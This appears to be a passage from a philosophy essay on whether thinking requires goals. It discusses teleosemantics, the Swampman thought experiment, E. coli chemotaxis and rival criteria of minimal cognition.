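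The man in the room has goals in a fuller sense, since he may want to get the answers right and go home, but wanting these things does not make him understand Chinese. Searle also imagines a robot that acts in the outside world, and he still denies that it understands anything.

This shows at most that goals are not enough for thinking. Whether thinking requires goals is a separate question, and only Leibniz, of the three, takes a position on it. He holds that every simple substance has both perception and appetition, an inner tendency to pass from one perception to another, which does not always fully reach the perception it aims at. In his view, then, everything that perceives also strives. This claim belongs to his theory of substances, and his argument about the mill does not depend on it.

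Block separates the capacity for intelligence from any wish to use it. He says a machine that believed acting intelligently was against its interests could still be intelligent, as could a person who didn't want to act intelligently. But both would still have beliefs and other wants. He also mentions machines that need only intact fuses to exercise a capacity, which suggests that a machine could give sensible replies without wanting anything. His lookup table, which he argues is not intelligent, could do that too, so the example doesn't show that a machine could think without wanting anything.

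## Swampman and the need for a history

Unlike Block and Searle, several philosophers since the 1980s have argued that thinking requires purposes of some kind, because something without purposes could not make mistakes. On their view, called teleosemantics, a state represents something because of the function that the state, or the system that uses it, has acquired.

### From mistakes to purposes

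The argument has five steps:

1. Cognition involves representation, which means having states that are about something.
2. A representation can be wrong. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains that every representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would not.
3. A state is wrong only if it fails to meet some standard.
4. Apart from the standards that people set, only functions supply standards in nature.
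5. So whatever is cognitive has states or parts with functions.

Causes alone don't seem to supply a standard of correctness. If a thought represented whatever caused it, it could never be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man who thinks "dog" when he sees a dog and also when something hits him on the head. We want to say the second thought is mistaken, but a purely causal theory seems to imply that his thought means "dog or blow to the head" and so is correct both times.

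Something can have a function that it fails to perform. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, gives the example of a gene whose function is to code for a certain protein. The gene still has this function when a missing enzyme makes it impossible to perform.

Even if every step is correct, the conclusion is weaker than the claim that all thinkers pursue goals. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it isn't trying to do anything. Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics comes closer to goals, because she ties what a signal means to the function of whatever uses it. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, give the example of the dance a honeybee uses to direct others to food. The dance represents the food's location because the other bees can perform their function only if the dance matches that location. But Mann and Pain also describe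 a car whose headlights come on when a sensor detects dusk. The sensor's signal has a function too, and few people would say that the car pursues a goal.

### The frog and the pellet

A signal from a frog's eye makes the frog shoot out its tongue in a certain direction. The frog catches insects this way, but it also snaps at a small dark pellet if an experimenter flicks one past. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, sets out a theory that would count snapping at the pellet as a mistake. On this theory, the tongue-snapping system uses the signal to catch insects, which is the system's function, so the signal is true when there is an insect where the tongue is heading.

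It is harder to say exactly what the signal means. The signal could be true or false in different cases, depending on which of three meanings it has:

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fly | true | true | true |
| An edible beetle | false | true | true |
| A pellet | false | false | true |
| An experimenter's electrode | false | false | false |

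Natural selection does not obviously favour one column. The flies that the frog's ancestors ate were food, but they were also small, dark and moving. Snapping at small dark things would not have helped if they had been inedible, but a frog whose eye ignored them would have missed the food. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories.

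If we ask what the tongue needs in order to do its job, "food" looks like the best answer. Karen Neander asked instead what the nerve cells respond to, and preferred "small dark moving thing". Frances Egan describes Neander's evidence, which came from toads, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. A toad turns towards worm-like shapes that move lengthwise, and midbrain cells called T5-2 cells trigger the turn. Prey that doesn't look like this does not set them off. Egan thinks this evidence should end the dispute among teleosemanticists in Neander's favour.

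If Neander is right, the frog's signal correctly represents the pellet as a small dark moving thing, which happens to be inedible. The signal would be wrong if an electrode set it off.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think the difficulty is fatal. They say that selection cannot settle the description under which a state represents its object, so the frog's signal has no content at all. Mann and Pain reply that a state can be true or false without presenting its object under a description. This is a fair reply for the frog, since we needn't suppose that it thinks of flies as anything in particular. People are harder to explain, because a tenant who doesn't know that the man at the door is his landlord may want the man to leave without wanting his landlord to leave. Mann and Pain say that Millikan can explain such cases in another way.

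### Where functions come from

For Millikan, Neander and Papineau, a trait's function is usually the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Animals with hearts left more descendants because their hearts pumped, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect.

Fred Dretske gave learning a similar role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He distinguished the event that triggers a movement from the structuring causes, which are the conditions that set up the system so that this event would produce that movement. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

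Suppose a cat runs to the kitchen whenever it hears someone open a tin. The sound triggers activity in its brain, which moves its legs, and a physiologist could explain today's run completely in these terms. But we might also ask why the sound makes the cat run rather than do something else. For several months the sound was a sign of food, and the cat got food when it ran towards it, so its brain strengthened the connection between the sound and running. The brain activity came to control the cat's legs because it indicated food, and on Dretske's view, this is how it acquired the function of indicating food.

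This gives Malcolm's opponents another way to reconcile neural and purposive explanations, since the neural one can explain the movement and the purposive one can explain why the circuit exists. Past and present causes are enough, as with the torpedo, and neither explanation requires a gap in the chain of causes. The cat's training and the evolution of its brain may have been as deterministic as its run.

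*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) summarises critics' objection to Dretske, which is that he explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know how a state's meaning helps to cause each particular movement. The brain's current state seems to be all that a particular run requires. But we do explain single events in Dretske's way, by their history. For example, we say that a bomb went off at noon because someone set the timer the night before, even though the timer's state just before noon was enough to set it off.

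Selection may also not supply a real standard. Bauer quotes the psychologist William James, who thought that survival could enter a purely physiological account only as an onlooker's hypothesis about the future. A species that dies out has not broken any rule. Even Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), says he has always been mystified that anyone thinks biology helps to explain norms. James was right if a standard has to be something that animals ought to meet. But animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make noise, and that is true whether or not anyone is looking on. If falsity requires only a failure to do what selection favoured, a frog's signal can be false even when the frog has done nothing it ought not to do.

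### Lightning in the swamp

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks up into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman leaves the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson argues that the Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before, that the sounds he makes mean nothing, because he never learned to use them, and that he has no thoughts.

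Millikan had described a similar accident in 1984 and also denied that the double would have beliefs or hopes. She focused mainly on its lack of an evolutionary history, while Davidson focused on what an individual learns. Davidson added that something created by accident could think, but would need time to acquire the right causal history. If so, the Swampman might start thinking some weeks later, and nobody who knew him would notice a change.

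The Swampman works the same way inside as Davidson, unlike Block's lookup table, which behaved like a person but worked differently. If Davidson's brain was deterministic, the Swampman's brain would go through the same states given the same sights and sounds. So if only Davidson thinks, a complete description of how a mechanism works now isn't enough to determine whether it is cognitive.

That is not absurd in itself, because some properties depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't genuine, even if no laboratory can distinguish it from a real one. But the forgery is made of paper regardless of its history, and thinking might be more like being made of paper than like being genuine.

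### Millikan's defence

Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), argues that the disagreement is about more than how to use the word "thinking". Psychologists can learn about people in general by studying a few of them, because people inherit copies of genes from a common pool and selection weeds out many harmful variants. The Swampman resembles Davidson only because their molecules are arranged the same way. We can infer that the Swampman salivates from knowing that Davidson does, but there is no causal connection between human nature and the Swampman's saliva. Millikan concludes that no science of psychology covers both him and us.

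Millikan may be right that the Swampman is not human, but he might still think, just as a whale swims without being a fish. Her argument that he doesn't think relies on functions. She holds that none of his organs works properly or improperly, because none of them is for anything. If his brain would make good soup, she says, that is as much its function as thinking. So nothing makes his states true or false. This follows if only functions supply standards and only a history supplies functions, but someone who thinks the Swampman has beliefs will dispute those claims.

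Millikan has a better argument about what the Swampman's thoughts could refer to. Suppose we use only his present dispositions to work out whom he means by "my wife". He would greet Davidson's wife, but he might also greet her sister in the garden, or a lookalike from Australia, and he would fail to recognise Davidson's wife in a good disguise. Millikan argues that we can't dismiss these cases as abnormal without looking at the past, because otherwise we have no principle for deciding which conditions are normal. Unlike Davidson, the Swampman never learned to recognise a particular woman.

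This is persuasive about thoughts of particular people, but less so about simpler thoughts. As Papineau admits, it seems odd to deny that the Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in, or the attractions of the dry bank. The fact that he has never met Davidson's wife does not show that he can't think the bank is dry.

### Papineau's two answers

At first Papineau thought a good theory could overrule our intuitions about the Swampman. *The Status of Teleosemantics* recounts how a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed Papineau's mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau thought it would clearly be wrong. He could say this is because they might be conscious, but most people believe that cows are conscious and still eat them. The usual reason for treating people differently from cows is that people make plans and form relationships,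 which Swamppeople could not do if they had no beliefs or desires.

Papineau answered by comparing beliefs with water. Chemists discovered that the liquid in our rivers is H₂O. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary desert might gladly drink some other chemical that looked, tasted and quenched thirst like water, but this would not refute the chemists. Similarly, he took teleosemantics to claim only that states with a history of selection play the role of beliefs in the actual world. He could allow that something else might play that role in a Swampman, and even that the Swampman would then have beliefs.

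This protects teleosemantics from the Swampman objection, but it weakens the argument from mistakes to purposes. If a Swampman could have beliefs without functions, cognition does not require functions, even if everything cognitive happens to have them.

By 2022 Papineau had concluded that the Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". Peter Schulte had argued that selection is not the nature of representation in the way that H₂O is the nature of water. Being H₂O explains why a sample of water behaves as it does, but a brain state's present structure, not its history of selection, explains what the state does, and the Swampman has the same structure. Papineau replied that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together across the kind, but need not explain how each member gets them. Eyes have evolved separately dozens of times, yet many animals can both recognise the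 same object from different angles and adjust their responses by learning. Similar selective pressures explain why these abilities go together, so he identifies representing something with having a state that selection has shaped to fit behaviour to that thing.

He says the same about animals that catch insects in flight, such as swallows, bats and dragonflies, which selection has given similar abilities. But if lightning made a swallow that caught flies in mid-air, it would be strange to deny that it was an insect-catcher. The history explains why these abilities usually occur together, but it doesn't exclude from the kind a creature that had them all by accident.

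Others doubt that we can ignore the Swampman just because he is imaginary. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to make the same objection using only real organisms. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, treats the Swampman as an illustration of how scientists reason. We can apply Richmond's idea to a frog created by lightning. A physiologist could trace the connections from its eye to its tongue just as she would in an ordinary frog, without asking about its ancestors.

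### An adder without ancestors

Egan argues that cognitive scientists already work this way. They explain an ability by finding a mathematical function that the brain computes and showing why computing it is useful in the creature's surroundings. For example, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel explained how a Tunisian desert ant finds its way home by proposing that it computes the distance and direction to its nest. This explanation does not depend on why ants evolved the ability.

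She also denies that mistakes require a history. Suppose a theorist matches the physical states of an adding device to numbers. If the device receives 57 and 43, it adds correctly when it goes into the state for 100 and makes a mistake when it goes into the state for 99. If damage puts it into a state that matches no number, it has malfunctioned without giving a wrong answer. None of this depends on the device's origin, so an adder created by lightning could also get a sum wrong.

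But the theorist has to assume that the device is adding, and Kripke's "quus" shows that other functions can fit the same states. Under one of these functions, 99 is the right answer for 57 and 43. Egan can accept that the theorist's interpretation supplies the standard, at least for simple systems. She regards talk of what a toad's cells represent as a convenient gloss on when they fire and what they do. The theorist's own thoughts are harder to treat this way, because her interpretation of the device is one of them. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that a pragmatic view of content is a stable alternative. She thinks that when challenged, it tends to turn into one of its rivals, such as the view that there is no mental content.

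Egan points out that scientists can't identify the function of a toad's T5-2 cells until they know what makes the cells fire, and by then they have already explained how the toad recognises prey. She is probably right about the order of discovery, but the cells' function could still depend on their history. Similarly, a bank clerk can recognise a genuine note by its watermark without asking who printed it, even though the note is genuine because of who printed it.

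Knoll (2015) takes a middle position in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*. Knoll thinks we can explain many isolated processes, including early stages of vision, as computation without content, but need content to explain processes that are open to revision in light of anything else the system represents. On this view, we need content to explain the bookkeeper's belief about an invoice, but not to explain much of the processing in her eyes. If Knoll is right, the first step of the argument from mistakes to purposes is true of beliefs, but not of everything psychologists study as cognition.

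### Purposes in the present

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), keep the idea of function but base it on an organism's present organisation. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and other organs depend on its pumping, and the heart depends on them. Swampman's organs depend on one another from the start, so his heart has a function, and can fail at it, although he has no ancestors. The approach draws on the theory of autopoiesis, on which living things continually produce their own parts and boundaries.

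Barandiaran and Rama extend this account to behaviour by considering habits. A river deepens its bed, and the deeper bed then channels the water. In a similar way, practising a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on one another, an action can help or harm the whole network. They count behaviour as goal-directed only if:

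- the system begins an action in relation to a goal;
- it adjusts the action, or tries another way, when something interferes;
- it ends the action appropriately, for example by recognising success or giving up.

A homing torpedo adjusts its course, but it doesn't recognise that it has succeeded. Barandiaran and Rama's own example is a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in babies. A baby finds a toy several times in one place, watches someone hide it in a second place, and then reaches for the first. They explain this as a failure of coordination among the baby's goals and habits, so the standard it fails to meet comes from its own organisation rather than from its ancestors.

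This partly answers Jonas, who complained that nothing was at stake for a torpedo. It doesn't yet explain what makes a belief true or false. A gambler's belief that he will win tonight may sustain his routines and friendships for years, and still be false every night. To explain why it is false, we need to know what makes it about tonight's result, and we can't learn that from how it helps keep him going. Barandiaran and Rama say they are mainly offering an account of purpose that different theories of meaning could build on.

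### If the mechanism does not settle it

If thought requires a history, a deterministic mechanism can be cognitive, but an engineer who knew everything about its present state would still have to find out how it came to exist to know whether it was. Selection or learning can give a mechanism purposes without changing any of the causes that now move it, so a teleosemanticist can reject the claim that a complete mechanical explanation excludes purpose. On this view, Davidson thinks and his double does not, although both are equally determined, so determinism is not what prevents the double from thinking.

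Wanting his hat can still make a difference to whether the man on the ladder climbs, even though a swamp double would climb too, supposedly without wanting anything. List and Menzies' test covers only the nearest situations in which the man doesn't want his hat, and in those he stays on the ground. A situation in which lightning has just assembled him is much more remote, so the double doesn't show that his want did nothing, though it may seem to bring back Malcolm's problem.

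If Swampman does think, cognition may still require purposes, but they must come from his present organisation. This is more plausible for his simplest thoughts. He is standing in cold water near a dry bank, and his survival may depend on telling the water from the bank. But to think about Davidson's wife, he would probably have to meet her or hear about her first.

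## A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient

Natural selection shaped a bacterium's ancestors, and its own parts keep one another going, so it should have purposes if either side of the Swampman dispute is right about where purposes come from. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, finds food by chemotaxis, or movement in response to chemicals. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* (Othmer, Xin and Xue, 2013) describes the machinery behind this as one of the most completely characterised signalling systems. People therefore mostly agree about how the cell works, even when they disagree about whether it thinks.

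### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It has several thin helical filaments, called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells in 1972 with a microscope that moved to keep each one in view. The runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and the tumbles 0.14 seconds. The tumbles changed the cell's direction by an average of 68 degrees, so they did not completely randomise it.

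The cell cannot steer towards food. It can only change how long it runs before it tumbles. *Estimating cellular parameters through optimization procedures* summarises the pathway that controls this, which has four main steps:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules outside it. One type, Tar, binds aspartate, and another, Tsr, binds serine. Both chemicals are amino acids that attract the cell.
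2. When the receptors hold little attractant, an enzyme called CheA is active. It attaches phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate group drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
4. When the receptors bind more attractant, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less often.

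Two more enzymes adjust the receptors. CheR attaches methyl groups to them, which makes CheA more active, and CheB removes these groups. Both enzymes work more slowly than the rest of the pathway, and they bring CheA back to its usual activity after a lasting change in concentration. Without this adjustment, a cell in rich broth would hardly ever tumble, even while swimming away from the richest part. Othmer and his co-authors call the system a "derivative sensor" because it responds to changes in concentration and ignores a steady level.

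Suppose, as a simplification, that CheA's activity equals 10 plus the methylation level minus the attractant level. Each second, the methylation level changes by half the amount needed to return the activity to 10.

| | Attractant | Methylation | CheA activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Attractant added | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| One second later | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Two seconds later | 4 | 3 | 9 |
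| Much later | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Attractant removed | 0 | 4 | 14 |

There is no attractant at the start or at the end, but CheA is more active at the end because the cell's methylation still matches the higher concentration in between. The cell therefore tumbles more. The methyl groups work as a memory, so the cell can behave differently in the same surroundings depending on what it has just swum through.

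### How biologists found the memory

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, responds to changes in concentration over time, not to a difference in concentration between its two ends. They used rapid mixing to change the concentration of an attractant around swimming bacteria from one uniform level to another in about a fifth of a second. A cell that compared its front with its back would then have found no difference. Yet the bacteria swam smoothly after a rise, with hardly a tumble, and tumbled constantly after a fall. In both cases they later went back to normal.

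In 1986, Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured how far back in time the comparison goes. They attached *E. coli* cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole cell, and gave them very brief pulses of attractant. According to *How the Motility Pattern of Bacteria Affects Their Dispersal and Chemotaxis*, the motor responded to such a pulse by turning anticlockwise more than usual for about a second, and then less than usual for about three seconds. Segall, Block and Berg concluded that the cell in effect compares the average concentration over the past second with the average over the three seconds before it. Mutants without CheR and CheB responded to the past second in much the same way, but did not make the comparison.

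*Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* puts this in mathematical form. In its model, the cell tumbles at a baseline rate, which a weighted sum of past concentrations raises or lowers. In a cell that adapts, the weights on recent concentrations cancel those on older ones, so a constant concentration has no effect on the tumbling rate, however high it is.

In these experiments the concentration changed around the cell. *Bacterial Chemotaxis in an Optical Trap* reports an experiment in which researchers moved the cell instead. They held a marine bacterium, *Vibrio alginolyticus*, in a laser beam and dragged it through the water. This species changes course by reversing its motor. The reversals stopped when the researchers dragged the cell towards a source of serine and became frequent when they dragged it away. The motor's behaviour depended on the changes in concentration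 that the cell met, even though a laser was moving it.

*Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* describes bacteria that pull themselves slowly across surfaces and compare the concentrations at their two ends, which biologists used to think all bacteria were too small to do. For a fast swimmer like *E. coli*, comparing concentrations over time works better. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* reports that *E. coli* can sense gradients with a length scale of about 10,000 micrometres, or one centimetre. In such a gradient, a cell that swims for one second at 20 micrometres a second meets a change in concentration of about 0.2 per cent, while the difference between its two ends is only about 0.02 per cent.

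### Climbing a gradient

Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, either straight towards the food or straight away from it, and each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. Over the last few seconds, the concentration around it has averaged 100 units. If the cell now runs towards the food, the average for the latest second might be 101. CheA then becomes less active, and the run lasts longer than usual. If the cell runs away from the food, the average might be 99, and the cell soon tumbles, which gives it another chance to turn towards the food.

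If runs towards the food last 1.3 seconds on average, runs away from it last one second, and tumbles last a tenth of a second, a typical pair of runs takes the cell 26 micrometres forward and 20 back. The cell gains 6 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or 2.4 micrometres a second. At that rate it needs about seven minutes to get one millimetre closer to the food, while a cell that could steer would need 50 seconds.

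Berg and Brown found a similar asymmetry in real gradients. Runs up the gradient were longer than usual, while runs down it were about as long as runs in a uniform liquid. Half of the runs in the example go the wrong way, and no part of the cell registers where the food is. The cell still reaches the food because its runs toward it last a little longer than its runs away from it.

### What chance adds

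The timing of tumbles is partly random. Even in constant surroundings, nobody can predict exactly when a cell will next tumble, because a motor's switching depends on collisions among a limited number of molecules. These collisions may be undetermined or just too complicated to follow. Either way, the pathway fixes only the probability of a tumble at each moment.

Biologists can explain why cells drift towards food even though they can't predict any one cell's path. Randomness also helps the cell, since a tumble lets it try directions it has no means of choosing. But the tumbles are just as random in plain water, where the cell makes no overall progress. It makes progress in a gradient because recent changes in concentration affect how soon it tumbles.

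An engineer could make a model cell deterministic by timing its tumbles from a fixed list of random numbers, like the one Ashby used for his homeostat. The model would still climb the gradient about as well, so chance doesn't matter to whether the cell thinks, just as it didn't for the vacuum cleaner with a Geiger counter.

### Minimal cognition

Pamela Lyon, in *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), distinguished two ways of studying cognition. Researchers who take an anthropogenic approach start from human abilities, such as reasoning, and ask which other creatures share them. Those who take a biogenic approach start from what cognition does for living things and work up to people. Sims writes in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that Lyon thinks a complete account needs both. But a researcher who starts from human reasoning will be struck by what *E. coli* can't do, while one who starts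 from biology will see that it senses its surroundings, keeps a record of them and uses the record to find food, as animals with nervous systems do.

In *Principles of minimal cognition* (2006), Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken hold that the simplest form of cognition is sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism senses its surroundings and moves, and its movement changes what it senses next. They count chemotaxis as cognition. When glucose runs out and lactose is available, *E. coli* also adapts by making the enzymes it needs to digest lactose, but they don't count this as cognition because the cell changes its own chemistry and not its relation to its surroundings. They also require the sensorimotor loop to serve a body that maintains itself, so a homing torpedo doesn't qualify. They do not go as far as saying that all living is cognition.

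It isn't clear why cognition should depend so much on movement. Sims gives the example of wild yeast in a mixture of glucose and galactose. Some strains detect that glucose is running low and start making the resource-intensive machinery for digesting galactose up to 3.8 hours before the glucose is gone. The yeast doesn't move, so it isn't cognitive by the standard of sensorimotor coordination. But if cognition involves preparing for future conditions, the yeast seems a better example than a bacterium that responds to what it sensed in the last four seconds.

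### Whether a cell needs concepts

Fred Adams rejects all of this in *Cognition Wars* (2018). He holds that cognition requires states with conceptual content, which can be true or false of things outside the system. Sims reports Adams's example of a person in a room that is getting warmer. When she senses the rising temperature, she also senses the rising average energy of the air's molecules, because they are the same thing. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Unlike a sensory signal, a thought presents its object in a particular way. Adams thinks bacteria have only signals, which drive hardwired responses, and that people who call this cognition are using the word for something else.

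The example shows that thinking differs from sensing, but it doesn't show that cognition requires thinking. Sims points out that cognitive scientists study many things that don't involve concepts. One of his examples is a baseball player who catches a high ball by moving so that it stays in a steady position in his field of view, without needing to think about the ball's path. Adams could reply that cognitive scientists also study things that are not cognition. Sims answers that Adams could not then base his criterion on what cognitive scientists study. Adams would have to say which of their work is about cognition, and using his own criterion to do so would be circular.

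This is a good answer to Adams, but it doesn't show that bacteria are cognitive. Sims offers his own criterion for that. He agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality, but thinks that intentionality comes in degrees, depending on how far ahead a system's states are directed. At the weak end, an organism has learned or evolved to treat one condition as a sign of another that usually follows, and acts before the second arrives. The yeast does this, but it can be wrong, and it wastes its effort if glucose dips only briefly in surroundings that are generally rich in it. At the strong end, people make plans for times after their own deaths.

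Sims excludes mere reflexes, which respond to what is already present, but this distinction is hard to apply. When a ball flies at a man's face, he blinks before it hits him. The sight of the approaching ball is a sign of the coming blow, and evolution has linked the two, so the blink seems to satisfy Sims's rule even though blinking is a standard example of a reflex. Chemotaxis is similarly hard to classify. The cell keeps going because the concentration has been rising, which helps only if the concentration continues to rise, so we can describe the behavior as a reaction to the last few seconds or as anticipation of the next few.

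Sims also denies that a robot cell that had learned to anticipate its surroundings would qualify. The robot might avoid places too hot for its motor but still let its battery run flat, because nothing connects the needs of one part to the needs of the rest. In a bacterium, every part depends on the same metabolism. Like Jonas's complaint about the torpedo, this argument doesn't rule out all machines. It counts against robots made of independent parts, but Sims suspects that a machine with something like a metabolism could meet the condition.

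### Agents that do not think

Fermín Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that both camps wrongly assume that a thing can act for a purpose only if it thinks. They must then say either that bacteria are mere automata or that they have minds, and he finds neither plausible. On his view, an agent is a system that responds to affordances, which are the opportunities and dangers its surroundings present, given its goals. A patch of serine is an opportunity for *E. coli* but not for a stone. He concludes that bacteria are agents but are not cognitive, because they lack the open-ended responsiveness of a thinker.

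The bookkeeper can put her total to many different uses, which shows what open-ended responsiveness might be. The receptor signal in *E. coli* mostly affects how often the cell tumbles. Fulda's argument that the cell behaves too adaptively to be a machine is less convincing, because the simplified version of its pathway adapts by following a fixed rule with two numbers. If a machine is a system whose parts explain its behaviour, the cell can be adaptive and still be a machine.

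In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) also describe goal-directedness without mentioning beliefs or desires. They say that goal-directed actions can be correct or mistaken, and that organisms start and stop them in response to markers, signs of the things that matter. For instance, human blood has to clot at an injury, but the cell fragments that start the process have no receptor for injuries. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein the blood usually touches only when a vessel is damaged. Because they respond to this marker rather than to the injury itself, clots can form in the wrong place and block an artery.

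*E. coli* makes mistakes of this kind. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that it swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and isn't attracted to some that it can. One of these useless attractants is a modified form of aspartate that fits the Tar receptor. We can't say whether a cell that swims towards it has failed without asking what the receptor is for, as with the torpedo that blew up a buoy instead of a ship. If Tar evolved because aspartate is food or a sign of food, the cell has made a mistake, even though its pathway is working perfectly.

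Bennett's unity condition gives some support to the idea that the cell has a goal. *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* explains that *E. coli* uses the same signalling system to find suitable temperatures and acidity, where the best value is in the middle of the range. Serine, mild warmth and the right acidity have little in common except that the cell usually does well where it finds them. But inside the cell, one rule covers all the cases: the cell tumbles less when CheA is less active. Bennett would probably prefer that rule as an explanation of how the cell moves. The rule doesn't explain why these conditions affect CheA as they do. To explain that, we need to know what has been good for bacteria in the past.

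### Guidance before thought

Fulda attributes to Descartes's tradition the view that an agent has purposes because it thinks. In *Grounds for Cognition*, Bogdan (1994) argues the reverse, that organisms think because they have goals. He says that organisms need information to find their goals, and that cognition evolved to supply it. A chemist can describe the molecules that a skunk sprays, but to explain why the skunk has them, we need to know that the smell keeps predators away. Bogdan thinks that, similarly, describing how memory works does not explain why any animal has a memory.

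Bogdan agrees with Fulda that goals come before thought, but applies the word "cognition" more widely. He describes a basic kind of guidance in which the goals are diffuse and nearby, the behaviour is simple, and the organism relies heavily on the laws of nature. This describes *E. coli* well, since it relies on diffusion to spread a chemical trail from the food. Bogdan says that the organism's cognition contributes little in such cases, not that it has none. He does not limit goals to living things, and thinks a robot could have them if it ran programs that maintained and reproduced its own structure.

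Bogdan offers the best reason so far to think that all cognition is goal-directed, but it concerns only why cognition evolved. Feathers may first have kept dinosaurs warm, and birds now use them to fly. Similarly, if cognition evolved to guide animals to food and mates, it could still occur without a goal, as it might when someone daydreams. To rule this out, Bogdan would have to show that guidance is part of what cognition is, not only why it exists.

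Adams and Rebecca Garrison propose such a link in *The Mark of the Cognitive* (2013). They argue that a process is cognitive because of its connection with actions that we explain by the agent's reasons. On this view, a cell has no reasons of its own. Longer runs up a gradient are good for it, but that is not its reason for making them, just as a bear does not grow thick fur for the reason that fur is good for it. The criterion also explains why cognition and goals seem connected, because a reason for acting usually involves something the agent wants.

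It is hard to say what the connection must be. The processing in the bookkeeper's eyes helps explain why she corrects an invoice, but so does the supply of blood to her brain, which nobody counts as cognitive. If only her reasoning counts, most research on vision is not about cognition. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, complains that Adams and Garrison rely on intuition here, and that no tradition in cognitive science mentions reasons of this kind.

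### The search for a criterion

Facchin thinks nobody can currently give a criterion of cognition. Philosophers want such a criterion to pick out all and only the things that are cognitive, show which approaches to cognition are worth pursuing, and settle which disciplines belong to cognitive science. It might describe either the everyday notion of cognition or a scientific kind, as chemists describe strontium. Facchin argues that both projects fail.

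The everyday notion is too variable. In one study, Italian and Japanese high-school students attributed mental properties to androids differently. In a Swiss survey, 44 per cent of people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent thought they were not. Psychologists' theories of concepts also suggest that everyday concepts rarely involve strict requirements. For example, people recognise a bird by its likeness to other birds, even if it can't fly or sing. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, that would not make it useful to scientists.

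To find a scientific kind, we would have to consult cognitive science, but its research traditions disagree about whether cognition requires inner representations. Evidence does not settle the matter, because supporters of each tradition can describe the same brain in their own terms. Even researchers who use the same mathematical framework reach different conclusions. Andrew Corcoran and colleagues reserve cognition for creatures that can consider what would happen if things were different, while Julian Kiverstein and Sims extend it to all living things. Facchin also rejects counting anything as cognitive if it meets any tradition's definition, because that would leave cognitive science exactly as it is.

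Facchin's case is strong against a criterion that does all three jobs, but that is a lot to ask of a criterion. Biologists have no agreed definition of life to guide their research, yet they know that a cat is alive. Similarly, we can test the claim that all cognition involves goals against clear cases, such as a daydreamer or a person doing sums, without first deciding whether bacteria are cognitive. Facchin also limits the conclusion to current cognitive science and allows that a criterion may emerge later.

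Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, doubts that it matters much which abilities we call cognition. People who identify cognition with sensorimotor control, anticipation or reasoning about alternatives do not deny that the other abilities exist. Gough thinks it is worthwhile to explain how each ability arises from simpler processes, but that calling one of them "cognition" adds nothing to the explanation. This seems right about *E. coli*. Lyon and Adams could agree on every fact about its receptors, methyl groups and motors and still disagree about whether the cell has a simple form of cognition or is more like a complicated thermostat.

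### The wasp and her cricket

People often cite rigid behaviour as evidence that simple creatures don't think. Their favourite example is a digger wasp that rechecked her burrow each of the forty times an experimenter moved her cricket. Dennett and the writer Douglas Hofstadter made her famous, and "sphexish", from her Latin name, now describes any mindless routine that looks intelligent.

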